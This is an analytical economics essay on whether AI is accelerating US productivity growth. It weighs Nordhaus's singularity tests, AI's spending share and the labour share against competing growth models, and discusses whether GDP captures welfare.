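In a paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on total productivity growth appear small so far, though they completed most of their analysis in June. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. AI use is growing quickly, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still consider large and lasting productivity gains likely, and they think growth may rise further as companies finish data centres and learn to use AI better.

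Timing is the best argument against crediting AI with the acceleration. Productivity growth picked up in the middle of 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause, because AI investment was still small relative to the economy when the acceleration began. But a rebound from the pandemic could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it later, and the aggregate figures would look much the same as if one cause had driven it throughout.

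Brynjolfsson is more confident. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", and estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. At first the official data seemed to support his estimate, showing growth of 2.8 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. But growth for the whole year was only 2.2 percent, later revised to 2.3. By September the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate for business-sector growth in the last quarter from 2.8 to 1.6 percent.

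Companies mostly describe AI's productivity gains as still to come. The St. Louis Fed studied transcripts of executives' earnings calls with investors and found that about 95 percent of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains. Executives have every reason to publicize gains they have already made, so the scarcity of such claims suggests that most companies are still investing in AI.

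AI has spread unevenly, so any effect should be easier to find in individual industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) covers the sector that includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. It has long grown faster in this sector than elsewhere, but the average since 2010 was 7.68 percent, so growth has sped up by about 6 percentage points.

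An industry's contribution to national growth depends on its share of value added, as in the Kansas City Fed's (2026) breakdown by industry, rather than its share of employment. The information sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but if it produces about 5 percent of GDP, an extra 6 points of growth there adds 0.3 points to national growth. On the same measure, growth for the whole economy was about 0.95 points above its average since 2010, so the information sector could account for roughly a third of the improvement.

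This is the most direct evidence that AI has begun to affect the national figures, though it doesn't show that AI makes workers in the sector more productive. Data centres need few staff and many chips, so output per worker would rise sharply as they opened even if nobody in the sector used AI at work. Much of the gain could be capital deepening, which output per worker can't distinguish from gains due to workers using AI.

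## Choosing measurements that tell the growth models apart

Even with perfect productivity statistics, economists would need a long time to tell which growth model is right. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI that follows past patterns, three very different futures have almost the same output per person for the next 75 years. To find out sooner, economists need measurements on which the models differ earlier, such as workers' share of income or the share of spending that goes to AI.

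### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of such tests in a 2015 draft, and a journal published the final version in 2021. The revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), models an economy that produces output from labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour grows slowly or not at all. Information capital improves at a fast, constant rate, and the economy invests a fixed share of output in it.

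What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs. In a model of this kind,

capital's share of income ÷ labour's share = constant × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Effective capital counts one machine that works at double speed as two machines. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent as machines improve, and growth speeds up because the economy relies increasingly on the input it can multiply. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero and the slow growth of labour limits economic growth. If σ is exactly 1, capital's share stays constant and growth settles at a constant rate.

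Nordhaus simulates a case with σ at 1.25, a constant number of workers and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years, although technology improves no faster than before. This is a Type I explosion, because output never becomes infinite. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income is falling toward zero.

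Nordhaus also asks whether consumers could cause an acceleration by moving their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly. He compares prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and finds that spending has tended to move slightly the other way, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percent a year. Telecoms, internet services and other information products were an exception, since their prices fell while their share of spending rose. But even a strong shift of this kind would only raise overall growth towards the rate of the fastest-growing industries, so an explosion requires substitution in production.

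The table lists his six tests of production, with his result for each and what later data add.

| What should happen before an explosion | Nordhaus's result | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | A later review of the literature argues for 0.3 |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025 |
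| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but slow | Still rising at about the same pace |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative: slightly slower than output | In 2025 capital grew 2.7 percent and output 2.6 percent |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive, but slow | Spending on AI data centres has surged |
| Productivity surges in industries that use information technology | Negative | No broad surge in TFP |

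The last test checks for mismeasurement. If statisticians were missing huge improvements in computers and software, the industries that use them should appear to produce much more from the same inputs.

Nordhaus calculated how long the trends in the two positive results would take to reach the levels in his simulation. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reaches when capital earns about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Information capital would also need more than a century to dominate the capital stock, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

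Another decade of data, including the start of the AI boom, has hardly changed the date when capital's share of output is projected to reach 80 percent. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that workers received 63.9 percent of output in early 2000 and 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The share going to everyone else therefore rose from 36.1 to 47.0 percent, or about 0.41 points a year. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2107. To get there by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.5 points a year, six times as fast as it has since 2000.

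### Whether trends would miss a sudden change

These projections assume that machines will keep replacing labour at about the same rate as in the past. Nordhaus himself gives a reason to doubt this. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for labour. He describes past automation as a race in which people invent new tasks while machines take over old ones. If machines became good enough to automate tasks by themselves, they could take over tasks faster than people invent new ones, and this change could not be predicted even from decades of earlier data.

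If AI raised σ to 2 and effective capital then grew 30 percent a year faster than labour, the formula implies that capital's share would go from 47 to 80 percent in about ten years instead of eighty. But the share would rise by almost 4 points in the first year, which is far outside its usual range. So the test could still give a warning, as long as economists watched for a change in the trend and didn't rely on the projected date.

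In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published article, one participant objects that Nordhaus uses little data, most of it fairly short-term, and a model with stronger assumptions than Roodman's. The participant also thinks that periods of fast and slow growth tend to persist, so several decades of slow growth are a reason to expect any acceleration to come later. Both points seem right, and the second supports Nordhaus's conclusion without relying on his model.

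In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Nordhaus's results but notes that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible model of a singularity. In Davidson and colleagues' model, for instance, growth accelerates because better software and chips speed up research, a feedback loop that Nordhaus leaves out. An economy could fail most of Nordhaus's tests while that loop accelerated inside a small industry.

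### The spending-share test

Nordhaus's tests essentially measure whether the use of information technology grows faster than its price falls, and the same test works for AI. If the price of AI work falls and its share of total spending rises, AI is replacing other inputs. If the share stays flat or falls, the economy can't make much use of the extra AI without more of those other inputs.

When the price of AI falls by some factor relative to everything else, the ratio of AI spending to all other spending is multiplied by that factor raised to the power σ − 1. The table starts with AI at 1 percent of spending.

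| Elasticity of substitution | AI's share after a 10-fold price fall (percent) | After a 1,000-fold fall (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 91 |

The price of a given level of performance is falling 5- to 10-fold a year, so the difference between these cases should become obvious within a few years.

Computing is the obvious precedent for AI. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

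The fall in computing's share is consistent with an elasticity below one, but it gives weaker support for Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. If the price of computing fell 100-fold relative to other prices after 2000, which is probably an underestimate, a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent, with nothing else changing. A drop to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.92. Jones and Tonetti can explain the gap because computers kept taking over new tasks, which added to spending on them. But the share then combines the effects of falling prices and new tasks, so it can't be used to measure either effect separately.

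The same problem affects any new technology. AI's share of spending started near zero, so that share has to rise while companies adopt AI, whatever the elasticity. Computing passed the test in the late 1990s but failed it afterwards.

A better version would track spending on tasks that AI already does. Suppose the price of translating a document falls by 90 percent. If companies then translate five times as much, their spending on translation halves, and bottlenecks elsewhere limit how much translation is worth to them. If they translate 20 times as much, spending doubles. Nordhaus describes an earlier case from the nineteenth century, when employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Machines replaced them completely, but addition did not become a large part of the economy.

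### What AI spending shows so far

AI revenue is growing quickly even though prices are falling. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion in July 2026, or about 0.3 percent of the $33 trillion US economy. The revenue figure leaves out other AI companies but includes sales outside the US. For revenue to rise while prices fall, AI use must have grown faster than prices fell. Both an elasticity above one and ordinary early adoption would produce this pattern.

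Investment is much larger. In February 2026, McGeever reported in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* that four technology companies had committed about $650 billion to AI for the year. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. This is about 2 percent of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad or to projects other than AI.

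These plans reflect what companies expect AI to earn, and those expectations may be wrong. If half of the $740 billion is spent on chips that must earn 37 cents a year per dollar invested, and the rest on buildings that must earn 10 cents, one year's investment would have to bring in about $170 billion a year. If customers don't eventually spend that much, the investment share will fall again, and that fall won't be evidence about σ.

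The share of output that goes to investment of every kind is another possible test. In an economy that grows steadily,

investment share = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × (capital ÷ output)

Jones and Tonetti start with investment at 20 percent of output, growth of 3 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, so capital is worth 2.5 years of output. At 30 percent growth, keeping that ratio would require investing an impossible 88 percent of output. If investment stayed at 20 percent, capital could be worth only about 0.6 years of output, so each dollar of capital would have to support more than four times as much production as now. A very fast acceleration therefore needs a far higher investment share, capital that is far more productive, or some of both. A flat investment share wouldn't rule out an explosion, and both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations hold it constant.

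### Reading the labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Small movements in the share mean little because the figures are revised. In September, the Bureau put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent, but in November it called 53.0 percent a record low, so the annual revision must have raised the earlier figure.

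Pay and benefits are also at a record low as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, puts the share at 49.6 percent, down from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970.

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the labour share should fall. But several other causes would produce the same result:

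- Large, very productive companies with few employees have taken over more of the economy. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.
- Unions have lost members, and companies have moved production to cheaper countries or bought imported parts.
- Lower taxes on capital have made equipment cheaper relative to workers.
- Owners of law firms, medical practices and similar businesses increasingly take their pay as profit, because it lowers their taxes.

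The last cause, relabelling, requires no change in how anyone works. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, from the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, cites Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick's estimate that it accounts for about a third of the decline. If that fraction applied to the whole 10.9-point fall in the nonfarm business labor share since 2000, relabelling would account for about 3.6 points.

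Tariffs can lower the measured labour share too. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 and its workers receive $60. If a new customs duty raises the measured value of that output to $102 and the extra $2 goes to the government, the labour share falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that the labour share, corrected for customs duties, has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared. He allows that AI may have affected particular industries, or that its effects may take longer to appear.

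The New York Fed (2026) finds that the fall in labour's share since the pandemic resembles those in earlier business cycles. In many past recessions, the share jumped as output fell, then declined during the recovery. Shifts of activity between parts of the economy also contributed about as much to the recent fall as to earlier ones. Little in the recent pattern therefore needs a new explanation.

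ITIF's *The false panic over workers declining share of income* rightly warns that a lower wage share doesn't automatically mean higher corporate profits, since national income has other categories. But domestic corporate profits before tax have risen, reaching a record 13.2 percent of domestic income in the third quarter, compared with an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic. Part of this comes from selling AI equipment. If Nvidia earns very high margins on its chips, the labour share falls even if those chips haven't yet replaced any workers. Competition could later reverse this effect.

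AI could also lower the labour share without causing unemployment. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis points out that AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but at a lower salary.

Wages help to separate some of these explanations. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers get a shrinking share of the economy, but it grows so fast that their pay soars. Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is evidence that the kind of explosion he simulated is not under way. Slow wage growth doesn't rule out every kind of explosion, because Nordhaus also considers a case in which machines are perfect substitutes for less skilled workers, whose wages fall along with the price of machines.

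### Comparing the models

Economists need to define carefully the rate at which machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti's estimate uses tasks that have existed since 1950, so it misses tasks invented since. Suppose people do 50 of an economy's 100 tasks. If machines take over five of them and three new human tasks appear, the human share falls to 45 percent on the fixed list, but the true share is 48 ÷ 103, or 46.6 percent. Researchers would need to add new tasks to the list every year and keep the old ones on it.

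The second is research productivity. Suppose AI triples total research effort, and software improves twice as fast with the same human staff. Progress per human researcher has doubled, but research productivity, which also counts the AI's effort, has fallen by a third. Ideas can therefore keep getting harder to find throughout an explosion. Researchers can tell the models apart by checking whether progress accelerates when the number of people and the supply of computing power grow slowly.

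The table compares three possibilities. In the first, advances keep getting harder to find and AI does not add enough research effort to make up for it. In the second, AI speeds up growth, but essential human tasks limit the speedup. The third is explosive growth.

| Measurement | Lasting diminishing returns | Slow acceleration under weak links | Explosive growth | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
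| TFP growth | Stays near 1 percent or drifts down | Rises by tenths of a point over decades | Keeps rising, to several percent a year | 0.8 percent in 2025 |
| Labour share | No clear trend from AI | Roughly stable, or rises if people keep some tasks | Falls towards zero if machines take over every task | 53.0 percent, a record low with many possible causes |
| AI's share of spending | Levels off at a low share | Rises during adoption, then levels off or falls | Keeps rising long after adoption | Rising from a low base |
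| New tasks automated each year | No lasting increase | Rises slowly from about 1.7 percent of remaining human tasks | Rises sharply; about 17 percent would support 30 percent growth at σ = 0.3 | About 1.7 percent on average to 2023; much faster in Anthropic's own research |
| Research productivity in software and chips | Falls about as fast as effort grows | Falls, and extra AI effort soon runs into bottlenecks | May fall, but total progress keeps accelerating | Fell 18-fold for chips to 2014; returns to software research uncertain |
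| Investment as a share of output | Little lasting change | Rises modestly | Probably rises a lot | Big technology companies' plans equal about 2 percent of GDP |

The entries are rough, and the models overlap. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation ends in explosive growth if machines eventually do everything, so the second and third columns can describe the same economy at different dates.

A measurement is useful only if the models make different predictions about it. Suppose a 3-point fall in the labour share in one year has a 50 percent chance of happening if growth is becoming explosive, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing such a fall would multiply the odds of explosive growth by 25, so someone who had put those odds at 1 to 50 should raise them to 1 to 2. A fall of 0.4 points is likely under every model, so seeing one should barely change the odds.

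Software progress and the automation rate would probably move first, because an explosion would start with AI doing more research and other work. Spending and the labour share would follow as companies adopted AI. TFP would probably come last, after years of revisions. No statistical agency publishes the first two measurements, and the best current estimates come from a chatbot's interpretation of industrial history and an AI company's ratings of its own work.

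### Whether faster growth would make people better off

GDP growth can also be a misleading measure of how much an acceleration would be worth. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed in his lifetime would not have saved him, because he needed a medicine that nobody had invented yet.

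They illustrate the problem with an economy that produces only food, where productivity grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, where productivity grows by only 1 percent a year. As people get all the food they want, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. GDP would eventually be far higher if nobody had invented quartets, even though people are better off with them. Slow growth under weak links could therefore accompany large gains in welfare, and explosive growth in the output of existing goods might be worth surprisingly little.

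Trammell and Jones propose measuring welfare through the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers need an extra $1,370 a year to accept a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the implied value is $1,370 × 10,000 = $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. People should demand more money to take the same risk if their lives have improved, whether through higher pay, better medicine or cleaner air.

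But they may also demand more because an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. Interest rates help to correct for this. Suppose people can earn 4.7 percent interest and prefer the present to the future by only 1 percent a year. They would save more unless the value of an extra dollar to them was falling by 3.7 percent a year. This gives

growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

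For the United States from 1940 to 2024, welfare growth comes to 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, or about a sevenfold rise. Assuming instead that the value of a statistical life grew in line with income gives a fivefold rise. A conventional calculation, which assumes that each extra dollar of consumption adds less and less to welfare, gives only a doubling.

The method handles new goods well, but its estimates depend too much on assumptions to be used to measure AI's effect. In the sevenfold version, welfare fell by 0.5 percent a year after 1980, which is hard to believe of a period that brought the internet and a large fall in deaths from heart disease. The choice of interest rate matters even more. The fivefold estimate uses the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point. Welfare rose about twelvefold if nothing is added to that rate, but Trammell and Jones report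 that it fell by more than half if four points are added.
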